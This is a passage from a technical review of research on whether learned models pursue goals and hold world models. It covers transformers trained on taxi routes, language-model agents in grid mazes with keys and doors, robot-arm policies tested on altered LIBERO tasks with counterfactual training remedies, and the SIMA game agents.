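Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence lists the origin, the destination, the turns as compass directions, and an end marker. The model learns to predict the next item in the sequence, so when a user enters an origin and a destination, it generates the turns. It is therefore an outcome-conditioned policy trained by imitation. Its only goal label for each route is the destination, whereas the relabelling methods also use places along the way.

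Researchers trained separate models on three kinds of taxi route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks. They tested the models on pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data. A route is valid if every turn follows an existing street and the model ends the route only at the destination. On the new pairs, 96% to 99% of routes were valid, and the shortest-paths model found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

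New origin-destination pairs are an easier test here than they sound, because the last part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. One recorded route therefore contains the correct turns to its destination from every intersection it passes. The data include about 630 shortest paths per destination on average, and many test routes were probably the end of a longer training route.

### Forcing the taxi off its route

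In the detour test, a program sometimes replaced the model's turn with a random legal turn or, in the adversarial version, with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The replacement became part of the sequence, so the model had enough information to work out the taxi's new location. The program also made sure that the taxi could still reach the destination within the length limit.

As in Tolman's detour experiments, the goal stays the same while the correct action changes. But no street closes, so everything in the training data remains true. In this respect the test is easier than transition revaluation, where an old route stops working. The table shows the share of valid routes.

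| Training routes | Detours | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

By a rough calculation, the shortest-paths model may have failed on nearly every ride with a detour. Its training routes average about 38 turns. If the test routes are equally long and each turn has a 1% chance of replacement, about 68% of rides have no detour. The model's success rates at that level were close to this, at 69% and 66%.

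The likely reason is that a shortest path contains no wrong turns. After a detour, the origin, the destination and the turns so far form a sequence unlike any in the shortest-path training data. Random walks contain many inefficient turns and include streets that an efficient driver would rarely use. The random-walks model was also larger, with 1.5 billion parameters against 89 million, but size doesn't explain its advantage, because the model trained on altered distances was just as large and its success fell to 4% when adversarial detours replaced 10% of its turns.

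The random-walks model cannot have been replaying a fixed list of turns for each origin and destination. With half of the turns replaced at random, 97% of its routes were still valid, whereas a fixed list would almost never have led to the destination.

### A map drawn from the model's routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the random-walks model seemed to follow. They had the model generate routes for 6,400 pairs of start and end points, then used an algorithm that added a false street only when it couldn't otherwise fit a route onto the real intersections. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional errors would not produce such a map, because when the researchers inserted errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate, the algorithm drew a map much closer to Manhattan.

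Another test, sequence compression, compares two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The model should accept the same continuations after both, because the taxi is in the same situation. The random-walks model scored 0.50 out of 1 and the shortest-paths model 0.10, although nearly all of each model's top-ranked turns were legal. A high rate of legal moves can be achieved without any knowledge of the situation. For example, in a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full, picking columns at random gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

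### A good map and a lost position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for the map in the random-walks model's internal activity rather than in its routes. They averaged the activity over many visits to each intersection to get its characteristic pattern. On new rides, matching the current activity to the nearest pattern located the taxi with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

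The model also uses these patterns to choose turns. In 200 scenes where the taxi was one turn from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the pattern for the taxi's location with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of the scenes, the model chose the turn that would have been right from that intersection. When they used patterns for random intersections instead, this happened in 8%.

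The researchers also found a "goal compass", a signal for the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set this signal to a chosen direction, the taxi went that way over the next 12 turns, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the model became much worse at reaching distant destinations. This is more direct evidence of outcome control than a success rate, because the intervention changed the goal signal without impairing the model's ability to choose legal turns.

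Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The patterns for about 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides, but forced detours repeatedly put the taxi in them.

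They tested this explanation by strengthening the correct position signal after every turn. Success rose from 63.1% to 71.9% in their version of the adversarial test, which replaced 75% of turns until the taxi had just enough moves left to reach its destination. The improvement supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

The original criticism holds up better for the shortest-paths model. In this model, Beckmann and colleagues could locate the taxi with 90% accuracy at only 12.7% of intersections. They could recover the intersection at the far end of a street in 23.5% of cases, compared with 89.2% for the random-walks model. Vafa and colleagues' probe had located the taxi in 91% of cases in the same model, but it used a different method and averaged over all cases, so rarely visited intersections had little effect on that figure. The shortest-paths model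 had a goal compass but completed none of the detour rides.

Too little training may also have contributed to the random-walks model's errors. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a network on the same routes for six passes instead of one. With 75% random detours, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original experiment. This rose to 95% when the network was also trained either to predict several turns ahead or to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next turn. The second method encourages the network to keep a compact record of the situation. Predicting several turns ahead left the compression score almost unchanged, at 0.64 instead of 0.65, so a model can cope better with detours without improving on that measure.

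*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns also helps a model trained on shortest paths. But it tested detours only at a 1% rate, which leaves many rides without any.

### Using the same knowledge for another task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a trained model can use what it has learned for a different task, which a detour does not require. Their method, the inductive-bias probe, starts from a known description of the world, such as the positions in the board game Othello. They assign each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model further on 100 labelled examples. If two games with different moves lead to the same position, the model should give both the same label. It should often give different positions different labels.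 The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of labels and score these two properties separately, with 1 as a perfect score.

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for treating equal positions alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer without this training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the model more likely to use the board position in new tasks, although about 90% of its preferred moves were legal.

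In their best-known experiment, a transformer learned to predict planets' orbits almost perfectly and then trained on examples of the gravitational force acting on each planet. Its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched these predictions, they got a different one for each of five groups of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. A simple method given the true masses and positions did recover the law.

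These models receive no goal, so the results don't measure outcome control. The researchers also did not apply the probe to the taxi models. The probe shows what a model learns from a few new examples, which may differ from what its network already contains. For example, a model could have an accurate map and still fail to use it to predict the new labels.

The two lines of work do agree that models tend to group situations by which moves are legal next. Vafa and colleagues found that when an Othello model reconstructed a board wrongly, the legal moves on the wrong board often matched those on the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns in the taxi model. The model could still tell individual intersections apart, and when it confused two of them, the grouping limited the damage because a turn that was legal at one was often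 legal at the other.

### An agent that can read the map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight language model from OpenAI. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model a text grid with symbols for the walls, the agent and the goal, and asked for one move along the shortest route to the goal. They varied the grid's size and wall density, and counted how many moves were optimal.

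On average, 97.3% of moves were optimal on 7 × 7 grids, 84.1% on 11 × 11 grids and 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. We would expect this decline from an agent that is trying to reach the goal but finds larger mazes harder. With no inner walls, every move was optimal, but in mazes without loops only 66.6% were.

To check for biases towards particular layouts, the researchers compared 300 grids with altered versions of equal difficulty. They reflected a grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapped the start and the goal. Each of these counterfactual changes keeps the size, the wall density and the length of the best route but generally requires different moves, so an agent that repeated the moves that worked on the original grid would usually fail.

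None of the alterations changed accuracy or success by a statistically significant amount, but this may be only weak evidence about bias. If the program that generates the grids has no preferred direction, rotating a random grid produces another random grid. An agent that was good at moving down and bad at moving up would do better on some rotated grids and worse on others, and the differences would cancel out on average.

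### A key that opens nothing

The researchers then added keys and doors. In one version, a locked door blocked the route, so the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 trials, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. An agent that could only head straight for the goal would have failed. But the researchers had explained in the prompt that a blocked agent must go to the key and then to the door, so the agent didn't have to discover this subgoal.

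In another version, the researchers removed the door and left the now useless key. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of trials but picked up the key in 17%. It made few wrong moves, and 75% of them took it towards the key. A wrong move made without regard to the key might often bring the agent closer to it, perhaps half the time on an open grid, so the 75% figure overstates the key's influence.

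In the third version, the two-route grid described earlier, the agent picked up the useless key in 67.3% of trials. An agent with no preference between the routes would pick it up in about half. The researchers also ran the same grids without a key as a control, but they don't report how often the agent took the same route there. The agent succeeded in 71.4% of trials with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 pairs of trials.

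Preferring the route with the key doesn't conflict with the goal, since both routes are equally short. The grids with one useless key are better evidence that keys distract the agent, because the prompt asked for the shortest route and the agent sometimes strayed from it. The researchers conjecture that stating the goal doesn't always suppress associations from training, such as the one between keys and games.

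The prompt could also explain the behavior. The researchers use the same prompt for all three versions, and it describes at length how to pick up keys and stresses that the agent needs one to open a door. When the agent sees a key, it may fetch it because the instructions seem to call for it. Repeating the test with a prompt that only defines the symbol, or with an equally prominent object that has no association with games, would help distinguish the two explanations.

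### Inability or lack of pursuit

As in the robot tests described earlier, a model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, even though it is pursuing that goal. The grid-world researchers treat this as a basic problem for any evaluation based only on behaviour. The shortest-paths taxi model scored zero at high detour rates, as if it were ignoring the destination, but its turns still depended on the goal. When Beckmann and colleagues changed its goal compass, the taxi's direction changed accordingly, with an error of about 26 degrees. The model had learned too little about the streets to reach the destination.

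The test with the useless key is less affected by this problem. The agent had always solved the harder grids, which had a door, so inability to reach the goal can't easily explain why it went to the key on an easier grid. The comparison still doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the prompt or responded to an old association.

To find out what map the agent was using in the ordinary mazes, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity. They then checked the agent's moves against the reconstruction. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that inaccurate beliefs about the grid, rather than a failure to pursue the goal, account for a substantial share of the errors.

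That conclusion needs some caution. On a grid with few walls, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a faulty reconstruction would make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the agent's moves also matched the real grid better than the reconstructed one. Editing the agent's activity at a single layer never changed its move in 456 attempts, whereas editing all layers at once always did. The taxi study has stronger evidence here, since changing the position signal at one layer usually changed the next turn as predicted.

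The researchers dropped a version in which fog hid most of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and went back to dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models mostly chose the next step without accounting for where they had already been, so the researchers couldn't tell from their paths whether they were pursuing the goal.

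## Robots given a changed instruction or layout in a familiar scene

Tests on robot arms, like the test with the useless key, can make it unlikely that a failure is due to a lack of ability. The arm works at a table where it has practised, among objects it has handled or at least seen, and the experimenter changes only the instruction or the positions of the objects.

Several benchmarks of this kind alter LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks that some policies could solve without instructions. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 demonstrations per task. In the Spatial suite, the arm moves a black bowl that the instruction identifies by its location. In the Object suite, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. The Goal suite has different tasks in a single scene, and the tasks in the Long suite have several steps.

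### Corrupting the instruction

The simplest test changes only the instruction. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Colosseum V2* on 28 simulated tasks they created, some for one arm and some for two. They used 100 demonstrations per task to train π0.5 and a much smaller imitation policy, ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), which they trained from scratch. They then paraphrased the instruction, removed it, or replaced it with either an instruction from another task or random English words.

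Paraphrasing the instruction lowered ACT's success by only 0.28 percentage points with one arm and 0.57 with two, compared with 19 and 24 points for π0.5. The other three changes had similarly negligible effects on ACT. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores its instructions. It probably can, because the cameras usually show an object that identifies the task, such as a banana to scoop or a charger to plug in.

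The two-arm version of π0.5 responds to language, but not correctly. Its success rate fell by 64% of its original value when the instruction was paraphrased, 72% when it was missing, 88% when it belonged to another task and 91% when it was random. Even a policy that followed instructions perfectly would do worse when given another task's instruction, because obeying it would mean failing the scene's own task. But a paraphrase requires the same actions as the original, so a policy that understood it would have lost nothing. The original success rate was already low, since this version solved only 12.6% of trials with the original instructions, while ACT solved 44.5%.

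Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found a similar insensitivity to instructions in policies that score far higher. They tested ten of these policies under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and starting positions for the arm. Rewriting the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop, 25 points. It lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 16 points, from 97.1% to 81.5%, whereas a new starting position lowered it by 60 points.

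To test whether this reflected good language skills, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed. Fang and colleagues found similar results on that suite, with 98.2% success without an instruction and 98.4% with one. The two groups disagree about the other suites. Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only on Long, while Fang and colleagues measured a moderate drop on Long, from 94.5% to 85.0%, and the earlier-mentioned collapse on Goal. The collapse on Goal is easier to explain than the absence of a significant drop there, because only the instruction distinguishes that suite's ten tasks.

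### Asking for something else on the same table

A blank instruction can't show whether a policy would follow a different one, so Fei and colleagues changed the requested object in the Object suite. They replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", with both on the table, and changed the simulator's success check to the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

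Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, on this idea. Its 50 tasks are feasible in LIBERO's layouts, but the demonstrations rarely or never show them there. Some have former background objects as targets, some require several steps with new targets, and some have targets that the policy never encountered in fine-tuning. The benchmark measures both whether the arm follows the new instruction and whether it reverts to the task it learned in that scene.

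| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

The last column makes these failures informative, because poor motor skill can hardly explain why a policy completes a task that nobody asked for.

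The policies might still have reverted to the old task because they couldn't recognize the requested object. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene in tasks that ask for background objects, without changing the instructions. Averaged over the three policies, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success from 20.0% to 40.0%. Part of the gain may have come from having fewer objects on the table, which makes a random reach more likely to hit the right one. But the arm evidently could perform many of these tasks, and the familiar object had prevented it from doing so.

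### Swapping the objects under the same instruction

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) introduces a benchmark with a test in which two objects trade places but the instruction stays the same. Other tests change the goal, reword the instruction or alter the objects' appearance. The paper argues that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect "rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set".

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark on π0.5 and on GR00T-N1.7, a robot policy from Nvidia, with 500 trials for each figure.

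| Suite and policy | Original | Reworded | New appearance | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, π0.5 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object, π0.5 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal, π0.5 | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long, π0.5 | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |
| Spatial, GR00T | 93.6% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 1.2% | 51.4% |
| Object, GR00T | 95.6% | 97.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
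| Goal, GR00T | 94.2% | 93.8% | 76.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Long, GR00T | 89.0% | 88.4% | 54.6% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

Rewording and new appearances are nuisance changes, while swaps and new tasks are counterfactual changes. In every row, both nuisance scores are higher than both counterfactual scores. Averaging the four tests would hide this difference. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports that average for each suite, alongside the separate scores. A policy that always repeated its old movement flawlessly could average about 50%, so π0.5's average of 73.9% on Spatial is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

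Scores on the new tasks need a further check because the released evaluation code contained an error. It took the policy's instruction from a file name that still described the old task, while the simulator checked for the new goal, so even a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed. Chen and colleagues corrected this. They also wrote a script that is given the new instruction and every object's position. It solved 90 of 100 trials with new tasks in the Object suite, so the tasks are feasible, although the script didn't have to recognize anything.

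The error may explain some very low published scores. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5 at 0% or 1% on new tasks in every suite, far below the 11% to 53% in the table. For swapped positions, which the error doesn't affect, its figures for Object and Goal (17% and 38%) are close to those of Chen and colleagues.

### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with the grounded and instruction-keyed policies introduced earlier, which they also express as formulas. Let s be what the robot observes, ℓ the instruction and a the movement. The grounded policy is

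π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ))).

Here r(ℓ) is what the instruction refers to, such as the soup can, and g finds it in the scene. The instruction-keyed policy is

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ)), with k(ℓ) = arg min_j d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j)).

Here f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and d measures the distance between two such lists. The key k(ℓ) is the index of the training instruction ℓ_j closest to the current one. It doesn't depend on the scene, so this policy selects the same kind of movement wherever the objects are.

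Suppose the soup stands on the left of the table in every demonstration. Given "pick up the alphabet soup", the grounded policy finds the soup on the left and reaches left. The instruction-keyed policy matches the sentence to the soup task and reaches left too. If the soup and the tomato sauce trade places, the grounded policy reaches right, but the instruction-keyed policy still reaches left.

We can see from the training objective why the demonstrations don't favour the grounded policy. π0.5 and GR00T both learn by flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into a movement. Training mixes the noise a₀ with the demonstrated movement a to give a_t = (1−t)a₀ + ta, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network receives a_t, t, the scene and the instruction, and has to predict a − a₀. Rearranging the mixture gives

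a − a₀ = (a − a_t) / (1 − t).

The network receives a_t and t as inputs, so the only unknown is a. If a is −1 for a reach to the left, a_t is 0.2 and t is 0.5, the correct prediction is (−1 − 0.2)/0.5 = −2.4. When every demonstration with the soup instruction reaches left, the instruction alone is enough to determine that a is −1. A network that ignores the soup's position can then make the same predictions as one that uses it, and have the same loss.

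More demonstrations of the same kind do not change this. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of LIBERO's demonstrations. With four times the data, its success rate on swapped positions barely changed in three suites and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% in the Object suite. They ran each amount only once, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

A policy can also identify the task from the scene, since each layout outside the Goal suite normally belongs to one task. Fang and colleagues attribute the failures in LIBERO-CF to this shortcut. After a swap, a policy using either shortcut would repeat the old movement, because the instruction is the same and the scene is nearly the same. We can tell the two shortcuts apart only by changing the instruction and observing what the arm does.

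### What the arm does when it fails

Chen and colleagues therefore ran 381 trials of π0.5 with specially constructed changes, and an annotator compared each video with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks in the training data. In 200 trials (52%) the arm performed the original task or something close to it. In another 59 (15%) it performed another task from its training data, and in five it combined pieces of several. These three outcomes together make up 69% of the trials. The arm followed the change, at least approximately, in 101 trials (27%). In the remaining 16 (4%) it showed no coherent movement.

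| Suite | Change | Trials | Original task | Another trained task or a mixture | Followed the change | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | New verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal | New object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal | Several changes at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial | New destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial | Reworded location | 60 | 1 | 7 | 47 | 5 |
| Long | New destination | 30 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
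| Object | Objects swapped | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object | Target moved 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |

The overall percentages depend on which changes the researchers chose to include. A familiar movement can still succeed when the location is reworded or the target moves by 10 cm, and 72 of the 101 trials in which the arm followed the change came from these two tests. In the 291 trials from the other tests, the arm showed familiar behaviour 87% of the time and followed the change 10% of the time.

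The labels depend on human judgment, but they seem fairly reliable. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the trials. The two annotators agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of cases (kappa = 0.78, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed in 74% of cases when they had to choose among all seven detailed labels. In the Goal suite, a program also looked for the demonstration closest to the arm's path. In 87 of 99 cases of familiar behaviour, that demonstration was of the task the annotator had named.

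GR00T behaved similarly on the same tests. It showed familiar behaviour in 73% of trials, followed the change in 14% and collapsed in 13%, mostly in the Goal suite.

The Goal suite provides the best evidence that the instruction matters. Its ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that uses only the image should not switch tasks when the wording changes. But π0.5 switched to the wrong trained task in 44 of 120 trials there, including 21 of the 30 in which several parts of the instruction changed. Chen and colleagues also replaced the internal state that guides π0.5's movements with the state for another task. The arm then ended up nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 controls.

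The evidence that the policy uses the instruction to select a learned task is weaker in the Spatial and Long suites, where the arm still performed the original task for 59 of 60 new destinations. The policy may have matched the new instruction to the old one, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or recognized the scene and ignored the instruction, as Fang and colleagues suggest. Each explanation could be right for a different suite, since training favors whichever cue identifies the task.

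### An arm that tracks the wrong object

When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, the arm adjusted its reach in 25 of 30 trials. If it were replaying a recording, it should have closed its gripper on empty space. They then kept the instruction the same, swapped the object it named with another, and placed that other object 10 cm from where the named one had been. In all nine trials, the arm reached smoothly to the shifted position and picked up the other object.

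The behaviour fits a policy that uses the instruction to select a routine, such as "take the object around here", and uses vision only to carry that routine out. The cameras guided the hand throughout, since blindly replaying a fixed path would have missed the object by 10 cm. But the policy was not pursuing the commanded outcome, because the named object was on the table and the arm took another one.

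Fei and colleagues found that moving the target object hurt most policies much more than adding distracting objects did, and concluded that policies remember where things stand. This memory seems to cover a region, within which the arm can aim accurately without identifying its target. A fixed coordinate would not explain the arm's success with a 10 cm shift.

Nine trials in one suite with one policy are too few to support a broad conclusion. Still, the results are hard to attribute to poor motor control, since the arm executed each trial well. They also show why success after a small displacement is poor evidence of understanding. Such success shows that a policy can use vision to guide the hand, which it can do without being able to choose the right target.

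### One instruction, two scenes

If the problem is that each instruction comes with only one kind of movement, the obvious remedy is to train on others. Chen and colleagues' version, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement because the scene is different.

In the soup example, half of the demonstrations would now have the soup on the right, with a correct movement of +1. For the same noisy input as before, the correct prediction is −2.4 with the soup on the left and (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6 with the soup on the right. A network that uses only the instruction can learn that both reaches occur, but it can't tell which one is correct in a given scene, so the loss now favours a network that also uses the scene.

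In simulation, a program produces the new demonstrations in three steps:

1. It mirrors the scene, for example from left to right.
2. It mirrors the recorded path of the hand and replays it in the mirrored scene.
3. It keeps the attempt if it completes the task.

Training then puts each original demonstration and its mirrored partner in the same update and adds their losses. The table shows π0.5's success on swapped positions, averaged over three training runs. All three versions kept the language part of the network fixed and trained for the same number of steps.

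| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 36% |
| Mirrored demonstrations added | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Added and trained in pairs | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% | 59% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the added demonstrations. Pairing adds 2 to 5 points in three suites and nothing in the Object suite. The benefit also depends on how the policy is trained. When Chen and colleagues trained the whole network, including its language part, success on swaps in the Goal suite rose only from 34.2% to 35.8%.

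Pairing mattered more on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, where the positions of drawers, sliders and buttons vary between scenes. The original data already show the same instruction carried out with different movements. Training on matched pairs of these demonstrations, without adding new ones, raised the share of trials in which π0.5 completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%. This comparison used only one training run per method.

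For the test on a real arm, people guided a UR5e by hand to demonstrate putting one of four objects in a box. Each policy trained on 400 demonstrations. The standard policy's all came from one layout, while the other two policies' were divided among four mirrored layouts. The researchers then put the objects and the box in positions that no training layout had included. The standard policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, the policy trained on four layouts in 30, and the policy that also trained on pairs in 35. In the original layout, all three succeeded in at least 37 of 40 trials.

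The comparison therefore shows mainly that demonstrations from four layouts work better than the same number from one. With pairing, successes rose further, from 30 to 35, but that gain could be due to chance.

### The mirror that failed

Chen and colleagues first mirrored the Object suite's scenes from front to back instead of from left to right. This early version of the method reduced success on the unchanged tasks from 94% to 24%.

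Their explanation is that the most prominent landmarks stayed in similar parts of the camera image even though the correct movement had changed. The policy therefore had to learn two different movements for scenes that looked almost alike. In the soup example, it would learn both a reach to the left and a reach to the right, but after the added demonstrations the instruction no longer determined which one was correct, and the scene didn't provide enough information to choose between them.

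Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects after the front-to-back mirroring, restored ordinary success to between 93% and 97%. But success on swapped positions didn't exceed 8% in these early runs, which used one suite at a time. It reached 71% only in the later experiment, which trained on all four suites and adapted different parts of the network. Visible differences between the scenes appear to be necessary for the remedy to work, but not sufficient.

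### Flexible selection or a larger stock of movements

Training on mirrored scenes might simply give a policy more movements to choose from. If the test layouts resembled the mirrored ones, the policy could pass by matching each test to the nearest example. To check for this, Chen and colleagues compared the 2,000 swapped test layouts with the mirrored layouts in the training data. The closest match differed by an average of 6.4 cm per object, while layouts in the ordinary tests are usually within 2 cm of a demonstration. In every suite, the swapped layouts were typically farther from the mirrored scenes than from the original ones.

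The results on the real arm support the same conclusion. No movement in the four layouts ends at a new position, so the policy had to adapt its reach to where the object and the box were. It may have interpolated between familiar reaches, but it used both the scene and the instruction to choose where to reach, which the standard policy rarely managed to do.

This flexibility was limited in the Spatial suite, where Chen and colleagues repeated two of the earlier tests after the new training. When the instruction named a new destination, the arm wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. When the instruction named a new object, the arm still picked up the black bowl. The difference comes from the training data. The same destination appears in different places across the suites, but every Spatial instruction names the black bowl, so the policy never had to read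 the word for the object in that suite.

Training on the mirrored scenes thus seems to teach the arm to respond flexibly to the particular distinctions that vary in the data. Average success on new tasks, which the mirrored scenes don't directly cover, rose only from 21% to 28%. Across the 381 test trials, the share in which the arm followed the change rose from 27% to 48%, and the share in which it showed the familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%. Part of that shift may come from other differences in training, because the baseline was the official π0.5, whose language part had also been trained.

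Varying other things in the training data doesn't have the same effect. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional trajectories with new lighting, camera angles, textures, wording and distracting objects. They produced these by replaying recorded actions in the altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded, so the added data include only changes under which the original movement still works. Overall success on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. But when the arm started from a new position and needed a different path, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

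These policies were all specialized for a few dozen tasks or fewer, so the results don't establish how a more general policy would behave, such as the version of π0.5 that its developers tested in unfamiliar homes.

### Amplifying the instruction's influence

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new demonstrations. At each decision, their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes one action with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

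a = a_∅ + ω(a_ℓ − a_∅).

This is Decision Diffuser's guidance formula, applied to finished actions instead of predicted noise. Suppose the arm would move to −1, towards the familiar object, without an instruction, and an instruction to take the object on the right changes this only to −0.2. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the guided action is −1 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the arm moves right.

On LIBERO-CF, the method raised π0.5's success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained network without language supplied the action a_∅. The version with the separate network also reduced completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, so it prevented many more wrong completions than it turned into successes.

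Guidance helps when the instruction already moves the action in the right direction, but not far enough. It would probably help less with swapped objects, where the policy has learned to link the instruction to the old location. Mirrored scenes address that link, but only for distinctions that someone thought to include in the data.

Guidance also can't supply a missing skill. Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real arm, giving it 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative task. They then ran ten trials on each of four alternative tasks. With zero, one and two demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of the 40 trials without guidance, and in 8, 20 and 30 with it. Two demonstrations of each alternative helped much more than guidance alone, and combining them with guidance worked best.

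## Agents and robots in worlds absent from training

The robot policies that kept repeating old tasks had each trained on a few dozen tasks or fewer. Developers of more general agents train them on many games or homes, then test them in a game or home left out of training. Replaying the exact actions from training rarely works there, because objects such as trees and sinks are in different places. But success in a new environment is only weak evidence that the agent is following the instruction. For example, an agent that chops down every tree it meets will pass a test where the instruction is to collect wood, even if it ignores the instruction.

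### Ten environments in training, two left out

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA 1, a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. It learned from recordings of people playing and carried out short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". It had learned language only from the descriptions attached to those recordings, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in them.

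*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to SIMA built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google language model that also processes images. Its training used three research environments and seven commercial games. In some recordings, people played freely and then described what they had done, which is relabelling in words. In others, one person gave instructions and a second carried them out, so the instruction came before the action. A larger Gemini model then added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of recordings.

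Finally, SIMA 2 practised in the training environments and earned a reward whenever a program confirmed that it had completed the task, so it learned from reward as well as imitation. An agent that ignores its instruction loses reward whenever the instruction asks for something unusual, whereas imitation penalizes it only if the recordings contain such cases.

The researchers tested SIMA 2 in games it was trained on, starting from saved positions that were not in the training data, though the maps, menus and items were the same. It succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced players, with the largest gaps in combat and gathering resources. In some of these tasks, the agent fails if it keeps acting after reaching the goal, so an agent that wanders until it happens to trigger the right event does badly.

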